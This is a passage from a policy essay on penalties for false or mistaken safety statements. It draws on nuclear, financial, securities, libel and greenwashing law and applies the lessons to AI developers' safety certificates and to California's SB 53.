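The rule lets the NRC fine a company for an honest error, but it does not cover individual employees and consultants. The NRC punishes them for false information under a separate rule, which requires deliberate misconduct. That rule at first covered only current licensees and their staff. The NRC widened it after a 1993 case in which an applicant had obtained a licence through a consultant's false information. The agency found that it could revoke the licence but could not act against the individuals.

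Suppliers that write technical reports for the industry may fall outside the accuracy duty. James Lieberman, the NRC lawyer named as the contact for the 1987 proposal, petitioned the agency in 2013 to extend the duty to them. The NRC (2015) acknowledged that the 1987 rule had not discussed information from companies without licences. It agreed to consider a change but later dropped it. The trade publication RadWaste Monitor reported that the agency had found only one case, beyond those an earlier rule had dealt with, of safety-significant bad information in such a report.

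That finding is the closest thing to a test of whether the duty makes statements more accurate, since these reports came from firms the duty did not bind. But it is a poor test, because the NRC could count only the errors that someone had noticed, and the licensees that used the reports were still responsible for what they submitted.

### The NRC's policy in 2026

The NRC's current Enforcement Policy took effect on 27 February 2026. None of the main changes listed by the NRC (2026) concerned inaccurate information. The draft that the agency's chairman, Wright, approved in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy* still reserves the label "material false statement" for egregious violations and still allows every sanction for lesser violations.

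Under that draft, a company will generally face no action if it finds and corrects an error before the NRC relies on the information or questions it. If the NRC has already relied on the information, the company should normally expect some action even after a correction. The NRC does not normally cite a company for a statement that was accurate when made but that new information or better technology later proved wrong, which matters in any field whose measurements are improving. This protection applies only if the company corrects the statement when the new knowledge arrives.

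The industry's complaint about spoken statements also influenced NRC policy. The NRC does not normally act on an unsworn spoken error unless someone showed at least careless disregard or the error involved significant information from a company official. It may act on an innocent error if it sent the company a record of the conversation and the company failed to correct it.

The least serious violations, level IV, generally go uncited, while the three higher levels can bring fines, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). The NRC took 71 escalated, or more serious, actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, but these totals cover every kind of violation, so they do not show how often it penalises false information. The maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes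 Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*, a summary of a federal notice. A licence delay will often cost a reactor's owner far more.

### New York's certificates

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers in the state. In December 2015 it proposed a rule, Part 504, that would require a senior compliance officer to certify each year that the bank's systems for detecting money laundering met the Department's standards. An officer who filed an "incorrect or false" certificate could face criminal penalties. The word "incorrect", read literally, included honest mistakes. Banks objected that few sensible people would take the job on those terms.

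The Department dropped the sentence about criminal penalties from the final rule in June 2016. It also let the board of directors certify instead of a single officer, and required signers to certify only to the best of their knowledge. Other criminal laws still covered deliberate lies. The change shows that the industry would resist personal criminal liability for error. But the original version never took effect, so nobody learned whether officers would have refused to sign.

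The Department used a similar certificate in its cybersecurity rule, Part 500, which took effect in March 2017. Section 500.17 required each firm to certify annually that, to the best of the signer's knowledge, its security programme complied with the rule. In its settlements, the Department has called certificates improper because the firm was not complying, without first finding that the signers knew it, even though the certificate's words look like a knowledge standard. The table lists some examples.

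| Year | Firm | Payment | Problems besides the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Residential Mortgage Services | $1.5 million | An unreported break-in to an employee's email |
| 2021 | First Unum and Paul Revere | $1.8 million | Missing multi-factor authentication, a second check on who is logging in |
| 2021 | National Securities | $3 million | Missing multi-factor authentication and unreported break-ins |
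| 2022 | Carnival | $5 million | Four security incidents, late reporting and poor staff training |
| 2022 | EyeMed | $4.5 million | A break-in to a shared mailbox and an inadequate risk assessment |
| 2022 | Robinhood Crypto | $30 million | Weak anti-money-laundering and cybersecurity programmes |

Each payment covers the firm's underlying failings as well as its certificate, so the figures do not isolate the penalty for an improper certificate. Robinhood Crypto might have paid nearly as much if it had never signed anything. All six cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the Department could penalise a sincere signer who had certified only to the best of their knowledge. In several cases, the Department examined the certificate only after someone had broken into the firm's systems. A firm with equally poor security that avoided a break-in might have filed the same certificate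 for years without penalty.

Under the original rule, a firm that knew it was not complying could either sign a false certificate or miss the filing, which also broke the rule. In November 2023 the Department amended section 500.17 to give such firms a truthful alternative. Each year a firm must now either certify that it "materially complied" during the previous calendar year or file a written acknowledgement that it did not. The acknowledgement must identify the requirements the firm failed to meet, describe the failure, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that the firm has already fixed it. The chief executive and the head of information security sign whichever document the firm files.

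The amendment also requires a firm that certifies compliance to base the certificate on data and documents sufficient to determine and demonstrate that compliance, and to keep them for five years. A signer who never checked can no longer defend a false certificate by saying they sincerely believed it. The firm certifies only that it "materially" complied, so a single missed update should not make the whole certificate false.

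The option to acknowledge a failure removes the worst feature of a compulsory certificate by giving an honest firm a lawful way to complete the form. The developer in the isolation example could use it to report that an engineer had found an open route on 3 May and closed it on 5 May. But an acknowledgement is a confession to the regulator, and the amended rule does not promise leniency. A firm that is unsure whether its failings are material still has a reason to certify compliance and hope it is not caught. The option will work as intended only if the Department treats firms that acknowledge a failure noticeably better than firms it catches.

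No public data appears to show how many firms have filed each document, or whether firms that acknowledge a failure fix it sooner. The Department has the filings, so it could publish both figures.

### Two federal schemes that require more fault

The federal government tried a certificate for software suppliers that carried no penalty for honest errors. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to buy software only from producers that attested to secure development practices, such as protecting the systems where they build their code. The chief executive or an authorised employee had to sign the standard form, finished in March 2024, which carried a warning that wilfully providing false information could be a crime. A producer that could not attest to every practice could explain the gap and submit a plan for closing it, much like a New York firm that files an acknowledgement.

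The budget office withdrew the requirement in January 2026. It argued that the process was unproven and burdensome, put paperwork ahead of real investment in security, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form if they think it useful.

These reasons apply to almost any attestation and have little to do with how much fault the law required. The charge that the scheme was unproven is correct, but it had been running for less than two years and nobody had tried to test it, for example by comparing the number of serious flaws in software from producers that had and had not attested. Its withdrawal is evidence that a certificate can be unpopular even when an honest mistake carries no penalty, but it is weak evidence about whether a stricter version would have worked better.

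Defence contractors face a more serious risk. Under a programme that the Defense Department began adding to contracts in November 2025, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still meets the required cybersecurity standard. If the affirmation is false and the company claims payment under the contract, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses plus penalties. The Act requires at least reckless disregard for the truth, so a careful contractor that makes a mistake owes nothing under it.

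A settlement from March 2025 shows how the government can prove such a case. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 for its compliance with a federal security standard, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142. The company did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle this and other allegations.

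The original score might have been an honest error, but after July 2022 the company had a document showing that the score was wrong. A strict rule would have made the company liable from the day it reported 104, with no need to use the consultant's figure to prove what it knew. Under the False Claims Act, that figure was some of the best evidence against the company.

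## How penalties for false claims suppress true ones

In the 1980s, utilities complained to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that penalties for honest errors made their staff less willing to talk. Strict liability for accidents should not discourage worthwhile activities in this way, since in Shavell's analysis, drivers still make every trip that is worth the risk. A company deciding whether to publish a safety claim also weighs the benefit against the risk, but it leaves out most of the benefit, because the people who learn from a true claim rarely pay for it.

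### Why a speaker who pays for every error says too little

Suppose the developer in the isolation example thinks it has found which safeguards stop attacks on models like its own. Publishing the finding would bring it $5 million in sales and reputation. Other developers, insurers and regulators could read the finding for free, and it would be worth another $45 million to them if true but do them $40 million of harm if false. The developer thinks there is a one in five chance that it is false.

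Publication would be worth $33 million on average to everyone combined. But a developer that must pay for the full harm of a false finding expects to gain $5 million and lose $8 million by publishing, so it does not publish. It would publish if it received the full value of a true finding, as a driver receives the full value of her trip.

Economists call information a public good, because any number of people can use it and the publisher can't charge them all. *Optimal Liability for Libel* (Bar-Gill and Hamdani, 2002) gives the example of a newspaper that exposes corruption. Rivals can repeat the story, and nobody pays the newspaper for deterring other officials from taking bribes.

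Developers capture more of the value of some true claims than of others. A customer who demands an isolation certificate pays for most of its value through the price of the contract, so the developer has good reason to sign a true one. A warning that models have acquired a dangerous new skill mainly helps other people, and it may reduce the developer's sales. If the same penalty for error applies to both, it will suppress the warning first.

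### One penalty, two decisions

A lower penalty would encourage the developer to publish claims but give it less reason to check them. Bar-Gill and Hamdani argue that earlier writers on libel overlooked the second effect. A newspaper decides how hard to investigate a tip as well as whether to print it, and the public-good problem distorts both decisions.

In the paper's example, a source who is right 70% of the time tells a newspaper that a politician is having an affair. Printing the story earns the newspaper $50,000 and does the politician $150,000 of harm, whether or not it is true. The newspaper can pay an investigator $10,000 for a 60% chance of a reliable answer, or $20,000 for an 80% chance. If the answer is not reliable, it is no better than the original tip. The table compares what the newspaper does at each level of fine for a false story with what would be best for society. The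 best choice for society depends on how much a true story is worth to the public.

| Action | The newspaper does this if the fine is | Best for society if a true story is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Print without checking | Below $116,000 | Above $595,000 |
| Investigate for $10,000 | $116,000 to $238,000 | $187,000 to $238,000 |
| Investigate for $20,000 | $238,000 to $357,000 | $238,000 to $595,000 |
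| Print nothing | Above $357,000 | Below $187,000 |

A fine equal to the harm to the politician, $150,000, always leads to the cheap investigation. That is too little checking for a story worth $300,000. It is too much for a story worth $1 million, because the investigation will sometimes wrongly block a true story that the public badly needs.

Where checking is worthwhile, Bar-Gill and Hamdani propose setting the fine equal to the public benefit of a true story instead of the harm done by a false one. Ideally, a newspaper would receive that benefit as a reward for printing the truth, but fining it the same amount for printing a falsehood gives it the same reason to investigate. Where checking doesn't help much, they would set a very low fine if the expected benefit of printing exceeds the harm, and a very high one otherwise.

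The solution has limits even in the libel example. If a true story is worth $400,000, a fine of that size stops the newspaper from printing anything. A regulator would also have to estimate the public value of each claim, which is harder than estimating the harm from a false one. The libel figures do not apply directly to safety claims, because a true story can ruin a politician, while a true safety claim usually harms nobody.

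A fine that makes developers run more network tests may mostly lead them to say nothing about whether a model could help a skilled attacker, which is much harder to check.

### Silence, vagueness and boilerplate

A developer that fears a penalty can still publish a report but make it less informative. Suppose its safeguards blocked 94% of a set of harmful requests in testing. It could leave out the figure, replace it with "our safeguards perform strongly", or put it after two pages of warnings that any model may fail at any time for any reason.

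If a developer stays silent, readers can see that the claim is missing and draw their own conclusions. If it makes a vague claim, the claim looks informative, and readers may not notice that nothing could prove it false. If it attaches boilerplate warnings to every product, readers still get the figure, but a real warning becomes hard to find among the others.

A researcher who counts statements will detect silence but miss vagueness, and will record boilerplate as an increase in disclosure.

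Boilerplate helps the speaker only if the law gives credit for it. Under strict liability, general warnings do not excuse a false figure. Under a negligence standard, a developer may collect opinions and add caveats because a court might accept them as evidence of care. Refalo (2008) studied both standards for newspapers and concluded that negligence encourages steps that serve only to insure against liability, at a cost to society. Refalo also found that either standard could be inefficient, but that policymakers need less information to correct strict liability.

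### How the courts made the argument

American courts have dealt with the problem mainly by requiring fault. In 1964, in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court held that public officials could win libel damages over criticism of their official conduct only if the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Ten years later, the Court considered libel of people who held no office, in a case brought by a Chicago lawyer, Elmer Gertz. A magazine had falsely said that he had a criminal record, and had called him a communist.

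In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.*, Justice Powell wrote that false statements of fact have no constitutional value but that some are inevitable in free debate. He warned that requiring publishers to guarantee every fact "may lead to intolerable self-censorship". The Court therefore let states choose their own standard for libels of private people, provided that they did not impose liability without fault. A state could make a publisher pay for actual losses only if the publisher had been at least careless.

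The Court applied similar reasoning to threats in 2023. Billy Counterman had sent a musician hundreds of messages, and Colorado convicted him without having to prove that he understood how threatening they were. The Court held that the state must show at least recklessness. According to MTSU's *Counterman v. Colorado*, Justice Kagan listed the fears that could make someone "swallow words" that are not threats. The speaker may fear misjudging whether the words amount to a threat, a court getting it wrong, or having to pay lawyers even after winning.

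A signer of safety claims has the same fears, but a fault requirement addresses some better than others. It protects a developer that honestly misjudged its network. It gives less protection against a court that wrongly finds the developer reckless, and a dispute about the signer's state of mind can increase legal fees. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), calls the courts' understanding of chilling effects "limited and narrow".

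According to UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the Court acknowledged that the rule would make it harder to prosecute some speech that the Constitution does not protect. The official summary by the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) calls this approach "strategic protection", which means shielding some punishable speech to protect similar lawful speech. Neither decision measured how much lawful speech the stricter rule had deterred.

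### Whether the protection covers safety claims

These cases do not make strict attestation laws generally unconstitutional. American law protects advertising less than political debate, and governments may prohibit false or misleading advertisements. The strict rule for false statements of fact in *Omnicare* has long coexisted with *Gertz*.

The Supreme Court said in 1976 that it worried less about chilling advertisers because they usually know their own products better than anyone else does and need to advertise to make money. Both reasons apply to the isolation certificate. They are much weaker for a claim about what a new model might enable an attacker to do, because the developer may not know the answer and may have no commercial reason to discuss the subject.

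*First Amendment Imperialism and the Constitutionalization of Tort Liability* argues against extending free-speech protection to most wrongs committed through speech. Many ordinary legal duties, such as the duty to warn patients about a drug's dangers, concern what a company says. If the Constitution required proof of fault for all of them, it would limit a large part of consumer protection.

A certificate that an AI developer attaches to a sales contract resembles advertising, while an essay by its chief executive on whether AI could cause a catastrophe resembles the debate that *Gertz* protects. A published risk report could be either, since customers use it to choose a product and legislators use it to write laws. A strict rule would have the best chance of surviving a challenge if the legislature confined it to defined factual statements in certificates and required fault for statements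 in essays and interviews.

### Liability can also make claims worth hearing

The argument so far assumes that people believe the claims they hear. Hemel (2019), in *Economic Perspectives on Free Speech*, compares speech to the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. True claims usually take more work to produce than false ones, and audiences that can't tell them apart won't reward the speakers who did that work.

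A penalty for falsehood can act as a warranty, as Grossman's work on car sellers suggests. Hemel recounts the case of the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company, which promised £100 to anyone who used its remedy as directed and caught a cold or the flu. A customer caught the flu, and the court made the company pay. Such offers are rare, but libel law attaches something similar to every damaging statement. Liability makes statements more credible and may increase their quality and number, which Hemel and Porat call a "warming effect" in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk* (2019). This works against the chilling effect, and theory alone can't determine which is larger.

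Suppose 100 developers offer isolation certificates, and 20 of the environments have an open route. Customers will buy only if they think a certificate has no more than a 10% chance of being false. If false certificates carry no penalty, all 100 developers sign, one certificate in five is false, and nobody buys. A new penalty then deters 15 of the 20 developers with open routes from signing, but it also deters ten of the 80 whose certificates would have been true. That leaves 70 true certificates and five false ones. Fewer than 7% are false, so customers buy from all 75 signers.

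The penalty has led some honest developers to withhold ten true statements, which is a loss to them and their customers. But without the penalty, none of the 80 true statements benefited the developers that made them, so honest developers as a group are better off with it.

Hemel also criticises the usual conclusion from the public-good argument. When a public good is undersupplied, governments generally intervene rather than leave its producers alone. They pay for national defence, regulate vaccines so that people trust them, and make homeowners clear snow from the pavement. If true safety claims are worth more to the public than to the developer, the government could pay for the tests or require developers to publish the results. This is a good answer for claims that a regulator can specify in advance, but it does not help with a danger that nobody outside the company has thought to ask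 about.

### The falsehoods that survive

More trust is harmful when a statement is false. In the certificate example, five customers who had previously stayed away out of suspicion bought access to a model with an open route. Arbel and Mungan (2019), in *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law*, describe a "seesaw dynamic" in which a stricter law reduces the number of falsehoods but increases the damage done by each one that remains.

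They imagine 100 restaurants, 20 of them bad, and 100 diners who will eat at a restaurant unless the chance that it is bad exceeds 40%. Each diner meets a former employee of the restaurant. Sixty of the employees are honest, and forty want to criticise their old employer whether or not the criticism is true. Without libel law, diners hear 52 bad reviews, of which 20 are accurate. A bad review therefore means a 38% chance that the restaurant is bad, so the diners ignore it.

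Suppose a law deters the 20 dishonest employees who have only a mild grudge. The number of false reviews falls from 32 to 16, so a restaurant with a bad review now has a 56% chance of being bad. Diners start to believe bad reviews, and 16 good restaurants lose their customers. A law strict enough to stop every lie would prevent this, so good restaurants suffer most when enforcement is partial.

The example covers only the law's effects on restaurants. The same law saves 20 diners from bad meals, so it may still be worth having. The example is also about false criticism of others, and Arbel and Mungan set aside false praise as a matter for advertising law. A false safety certificate is praise of oneself, so it misleads customers rather than a rival. A regulator can still learn from the example that announcing a heavy penalty without paying for inspections could make customers too trusting.

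*Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences* models the choice more formally and finds that libel laws can make speech unreliable either by being too lax to deter baseless statements or by being so strict that they deter true criticism. Moderate liability is often best, but the right level depends heavily on how well courts can recognise a weak claim.

All these models assume that audiences notice the law. Arbel (2023), in *The Credibility Effect*, tested this in experiments and found that libel law made people more trusting. In the first experiment, described in a 2022 draft, 200 Americans read reports said to come from an imaginary state. Some were told that people who made false accusations there would probably have to pay, and others that such people probably would not. The first group rated the accusations 19% more credible.

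That experiment told people about the law just before asking, so it shows that they can take liability into account but not whether they usually do. A second one asked 200 people in Britain and the United States to rate news reports before mentioning the law. They gave more credence to the reports they later thought would be easier to sue over if false, but something else about the reports could explain this correlation. The draft also cites a study of food labels in which shoppers trusted regulated health claims about as much as unregulated ones. Safety claims about AI resemble food labels more than accusations of theft, though a regulator or a corporate customer would probably pay closer attention to the law than a shopper does.

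Another result was that where libel law was effective, people thought worse of the target of an accusation who did not sue. Readers of a safety certificate might similarly take a regulator's inaction as confirmation that the certificate is true, even if no inspector has looked at it.

### Letting speakers choose their liability

Hemel suggests letting speakers choose how much liability to accept. A confident developer could sign under a strict rule and display a mark showing this, while a less certain one could publish under a lenient rule and be trusted less. British newspapers already have a version of this choice. Members of the Independent Press Standards Organisation can display its mark, and the organisation can fine them up to £1 million for breaking its code.

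The *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times* chose not to join. They may have thought their reputations were enough. If well-known AI developers did the same, customers could infer little from a missing mark, because both the most and the least trusted firms would lack one. The option would also produce few warnings about dangerous capabilities, since a developer gains little from having such a warning believed.

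### What happened when forecasts became safer to publish

The best-known attempt to reverse this chilling effect is a US law passed in December 1995, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Companies had complained that shareholders sued whenever a forecast failed and the share price fell. The Act's safe harbour for forecasts protects a company in private lawsuits if it labels the statement as a forecast and attaches "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. A company without such warnings is still protected unless the shareholders prove that it knew the forecast was false or misleading.

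Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, compared 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies before and after the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Afterward, more of the companies forecast sales and earnings, and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The increase was larger at companies that had faced a higher risk of lawsuits, as one would expect if that risk had deterred them from forecasting.

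The study found no sign that forecasts had become less accurate, so the forecasts companies had been withholding seem to have been about as good as the ones they had been publishing. This is the clearest evidence that fear of liability suppresses useful statements.

This evidence is limited. The Act covered every listed company at once, so there was no comparable group without the protection, and technology companies had other reasons to talk to investors in the late 1990s. More importantly, the shareholder suits at issue mostly alleged fraud, which already required proof of intent or something close to it, and the Act protected defendants further. The evidence shows that companies fear lawsuits even when the law requires proof of fault, but not how much more they would fear a rule that doesn't require it.

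Nelson and Pritchard (2016) found in *Carrot or Stick?* that companies at greater risk of lawsuits listed more risks in their reports, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. The differences were largest while these warnings were voluntary, before the SEC required all companies to list their main risks. A law that rewards specific warnings can apparently get them, rather than boilerplate, from firms at risk of lawsuits, although a longer list is not necessarily more accurate.

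### When the risk of lawsuits rises or falls

Later studies have found conflicting effects of litigation risk. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined companies involved in 827 class actions over their disclosures and found that they gave investors less information after the lawsuits than before. But shareholders had accused these companies of misleading them, so some of the statements the companies stopped making may have been misleading.

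*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) examined state laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Companies in those states began to disclose more, including more earnings forecasts. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite after changes in federal securities law. Companies issued fewer forecasts when they expected lawsuit risk to fall, and more when they expected it to rise.

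Both results make sense if companies fear being sued for silence as well as for speech. A company that knows its profits will disappoint can reduce later lawsuits by warning investors early. It has less reason to do so when lawsuits are less likely. How liability for false statements affects the amount companies disclose therefore depends on whether the law also penalises silence. A rule that punishes false safety claims but not the concealment of known dangers would probably suppress more warnings than securities law does.

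### Canada's environmental claims

In June 2024 Canada changed its Competition Act so that a company advertising the environmental benefits of its business had to have "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". The burden of proof was on the company. The maximum penalty was at least C$10 million and could reach 3% of worldwide revenue. Intent did not matter, but a company could avoid a financial penalty by proving due diligence.

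The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil-sands companies, responded by removing everything from its website. It said nobody knew how the authorities would interpret and apply the law. Several of its members also removed environmental material or restricted access to it. The authorities had not yet brought a case under the new provisions, and the competition regulator did not publish its final guidelines until a year later.

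Nobody established whether the removed statements were true. Some of the Alliance's claims were already in doubt, because the regulator had been investigating its advertising since 2023, after a complaint from Greenpeace. But the Alliance took down its whole site, which must have included accurate descriptions of its members and projects. The removal may have been partly a protest, since an empty website drew attention to a law that the companies wanted to change.

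The Royal Bank of Canada is a better test. In 2025 it dropped its goal of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, citing the new law. It also said that a review of its calculation method had found that it might not have measured some of the activities properly. The law seems to have made the bank check a claim that it should have checked earlier. Dropping the figure counts as a chilling effect only if a corrected version would have been both true and useful.

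The Canadian rule could suppress true statements because it prohibited accurate claims that lacked adequate substantiation, which a strict rule against falsehood would not do. Companies also could not be sure which methods counted as internationally recognised. The due diligence defence apparently did little to reassure those that didn't know what diligence required. A regulator of AI safety claims would create the same uncertainty if it demanded recognised methods, because the field has few of them.

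In its November 2025 budget, the federal government proposed to loosen the rules, saying they were creating uncertainty for investors and causing some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. It would delete the reference to internationally recognised methodology and stop private parties from bringing greenwashing cases directly to the Competition Tribunal. Companies would still have to substantiate their claims. Researchers could learn more from this change than from the original removals by comparing archived pages with whatever companies put back and counting the old claims that returned unchanged.

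### The argument over California's rule

In September 2025, California adopted SB 53, a law that includes a rule against false statements by AI developers. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarised the law and welcomed it. One commenter objected that a penalty for "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk would give AI companies a reason to avoid the subject. Another commenter pointed out that the rule exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, and guessed that a prosecutor would find it hard to prove otherwise.

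The objector answered that silence was probably even safer. The pressure to stay silent would be greatest when a company's view differed from what most people believed at the time, as happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. This objection is serious because a judge deciding whether an unusual warning was "reasonable" will probably look at what other experts were saying. The exemption therefore protects conventional statements better than the warnings that the public most needs to hear.

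A participant called tlevin replied that companies could not stay silent, because the law also requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarise their assessments of particular models. The objector accepted that these duties might make the law good overall, but said they did not apply to interviews and blog posts, where a company could still say nothing. tlevin eventually agreed that the incentive to stay silent existed, but argued that the penalty was worth having as long as companies had to publish enough detail.

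Another commenter thought companies already had plenty of reasons to avoid talking about catastrophe. If so, the rule may change little, although a small added deterrent could still matter to an employee deciding whether to mention a worrying result in an interview. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about what companies had stopped saying. The required reports would not provide it, because a company can meet its duty to publish an assessment while its staff become more guarded elsewhere.

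## Defences, discounts and duties to correct

The good-faith exemption in California's law is one way to spare honest speakers. Legislatures have tried others, which differ in how much reason they leave firms to test the claims they sign.

### Strict for the company, lenient for the people

Section 11 of the Securities Act, the rule at issue in *Omnicare*, gives a defence to almost everyone who can be sued under it except the company that issued the shares. The section, headed *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code, lets investors sue the company if they bought shares covered by a materially false registration statement. They can also sue everyone who signed the statement, every director, the underwriters who sold the shares, and any accountant or other expert who agreed to be named as certifying part of it.

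The company is liable even if it took care. Other defendants can avoid liability if they prove that, "after reasonable investigation", they had reasonable ground to believe the statements were true, and did believe them. The standard is the care that a prudent man would take in managing his own property. Directors don't have to investigate the parts that a named expert certified if they did not believe those parts were untrue and had no reasonable ground to. A director can also avoid liability by resigning before the document takes effect and telling the SEC in writing that he won't be responsible for it.

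If a similar rule covered the isolation certificate, the developer would pay a penalty for the open route however well its engineers had tested, but its head of security would owe nothing if she could produce the tests. This would partly solve the problem of salaried signers refusing to certify anything, because they could protect themselves by doing their jobs properly. The developer would keep the stronger incentive to test that strict liability provides.

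Section 11 also caps damages. Investors can't recover more than the offering price of their shares, and an underwriter is normally liable for no more than the total price of the shares it sold to the public. People are less likely to refuse to sign when they can calculate the most they could lose.

The rule on experts is the easiest part to exploit. Directors have less to investigate when more of the document is presented as an expert's work, so they gain by presenting as much of it that way as possible. If a developer hired an outside firm to certify its network, and the firm relied on the developer's own diagram, the directors could cite the expert in their defence even though no one had tested the network's connections. The expert would need to show that it had made a reasonable investigation itself, and relying on the diagram probably wouldn't be enough. Customers could still recover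 from the developer if it had the money.

### What the burden of proof is worth

Section 11, like England's Misrepresentation Act, requires defendants to prove that they took care, so a director who kept no record of what he checked will probably lose.

In the earlier calculation, which used invented figures, the developer gained $20 million from its certificate and faced a one in four chance of a $200 million penalty if the certificate was false, or $50 million on average. Suppose the law requires proof of negligence, and the regulator can prove it against only 40% of the developers it catches that ran no test. The average penalty for an untested false claim falls to $20 million, no more than the claim earns, so the developer never runs the $3 million test.

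If the developer has to prove it took care, and one careless firm in ten fools the court, the average penalty is $45 million. The developer then tests whenever it sees more than a 12% chance that the claim is false, compared with 10% under strict liability. Moving the burden of proof therefore restores nearly all of the incentive to test that was lost under the negligence standard.

Some careful firms pay penalties because they can't document what they did. If one in ten can't, an error that testing missed costs a careful firm $5 million on average. Small firms are likely to suffer most, because they keep fewer records. Firms also learn to produce records for a judge to read, such as minutes of perfunctory meetings. A regulator can make this harder by accepting only evidence that the testing itself generates, such as time-stamped connection logs.

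Section 11 also requires defendants to prove that any part of an investor's loss came from something other than the false statement. A similar rule would help a customer suing over a safety certificate, because the developer usually knows more than the customer about what its model did.

### A smaller offence for errors and a larger one for lies

Until March 2024, filing false information at Companies House, the British company registry, was a crime only if the filer acted knowingly or recklessly. Prosecutions were rare. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2018) reported that Companies House believed Kevin Brewer was the first director to be prosecuted for the offence. In 2013 Brewer had registered a company and listed Vince Cable, then the business secretary, as a director and shareholder without Cable's knowledge. Brewer then wrote to Cable to tell him, which gave prosecutors unusually good evidence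 that Brewer knew the filing was false.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 replaced this offence with two. Under its section on *General false statement offences*, anyone who files a materially misleading, false or deceptive document "without reasonable excuse" commits the basic offence and faces a fine. Anyone who does so knowingly commits the aggravated offence and faces up to two years in prison. When a firm commits either offence, so does every officer in default.

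The words "reasonable excuse" are meant to protect companies that reasonably relied on someone else's information and professionals who made an honest mistake. Courts have sometimes read the same words more strictly in other statutes. In *Reading Borough Council v Hussain* (2006), a minicab driver had taken off his identity badge for a prayer break and forgotten to put it back on. Mr Justice Sullivan held in the High Court that forgetfulness alone could not be a reasonable excuse, although he thought the driver should not be punished and was surprised that the council had prosecuted. He also warned against carrying the meaning of the phrase from one statute to another. Even so, the case might weaken the defence of a developer that forgot to update a certificate after changing its firewall.

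English law is also unclear about who has to prove the excuse. The *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980* puts the burden on a defendant who relies on one, and Sullivan applied that rule to the driver. But in *Regina v Charles* (2009), the Court of Appeal required the prosecution to prove that a man accused of breaching an antisocial behaviour order had no reasonable excuse. Magistrates try the basic filing offence, which suggests that the filer bears the burden. A legislature that wants defendants to bear it for safety claims should write that into the law, as Congress did in section 11.

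Graded penalties let a regulator punish an error without calling it a lie, as American utilities had wanted the NRC to do. They also reduce the damage when a court wrongly penalises a true claim. At the earlier 5% risk of such a mistake, each true claim costs the developer an average of $10 million if the penalty is $200 million, but $6 million if the penalty for an honest error is $120 million. However, the developer also tests less, since it now signs a claim without checking it if the chance that the claim is false is no more than 30%, instead of 10%.

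The lower penalty, for false claims the developer didn't know were false, can't fall much further. Below $80 million, a false claim costs the developer less on average than the $20 million it earns, so the developer signs without testing, however doubtful the claim is. The lower penalty has to be high enough to make staying ignorant unprofitable, however large the penalty for lying is.

British practice may not pass that test. Instead of prosecuting, Companies House can impose a penalty itself if it is satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that somebody committed an offence. Under guidance from Companies House (2024), the penalty is £500 for a first "serious" offence and £750 for a first "very serious" one. The basic filing offence appears to be "serious" and the aggravated offence "very serious", so the penalty for a deliberate lie would be only £250 higher than for an inexcusable error. Prosecution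 remains available for the worst cases, but a registry with little money will be tempted to impose the easy penalty without investigating what the filer knew.

### Paying less for owning up

Suppose the developer finds the open route a month after signing. If it says nothing, it pays the full penalty *F* with probability *d*, or *dF* on average. If it reports the error, it pays a reduced penalty *R* for certain. A risk-neutral developer therefore reports if *R* is below *dF*. For example, if it has a one in four chance of paying a $200 million penalty, it reports if the reduced penalty is below $50 million.

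A discount for developers that report their own errors applies the argument of *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), which identifies two advantages of self-reporting. The state saves money because it does not have to catch people who come forward, and those people face a known penalty instead of the risk of a larger one. Deterrence need not suffer, because a developer that expects to pay $49 million after reporting an error has almost as much reason to avoid the error as one that would lose an average of $50 million by hiding it. For safety claims, self-reporting also means that customers and regulators stop relying on a false certificate sooner.

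The right discount depends on how likely the regulator is to find the error without a report. If the chance is one in ten, the reduced penalty must be below $20 million. If the only trace of the open route is in the developer's own logs and the chance is one in 50, the penalty must be below $4 million. Only the developer knows which case applies, so a single discount will mostly lead developers to report errors that were fairly likely to be discovered anyway.

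A very large discount creates a different problem. Suppose the developer has a four in five chance of discovering a false claim before the regulator does. The table shows how the discount affects whether the developer runs the $3 million test before signing.

| Penalty after a voluntary correction | Average cost of a false claim | Developer signs without testing if the chance of falsity is |
|---|---|---|
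| No discount, so errors stay hidden | $50 million | Below 10% |
| $49 million | $49.2 million | Below about 10% |
| $20 million | $26 million | Below 50% |
| Nothing | $10 million | Anything |

With a complete waiver, the developer does best to sign first and check later, keeping the $20 million and reporting any fault it finds.

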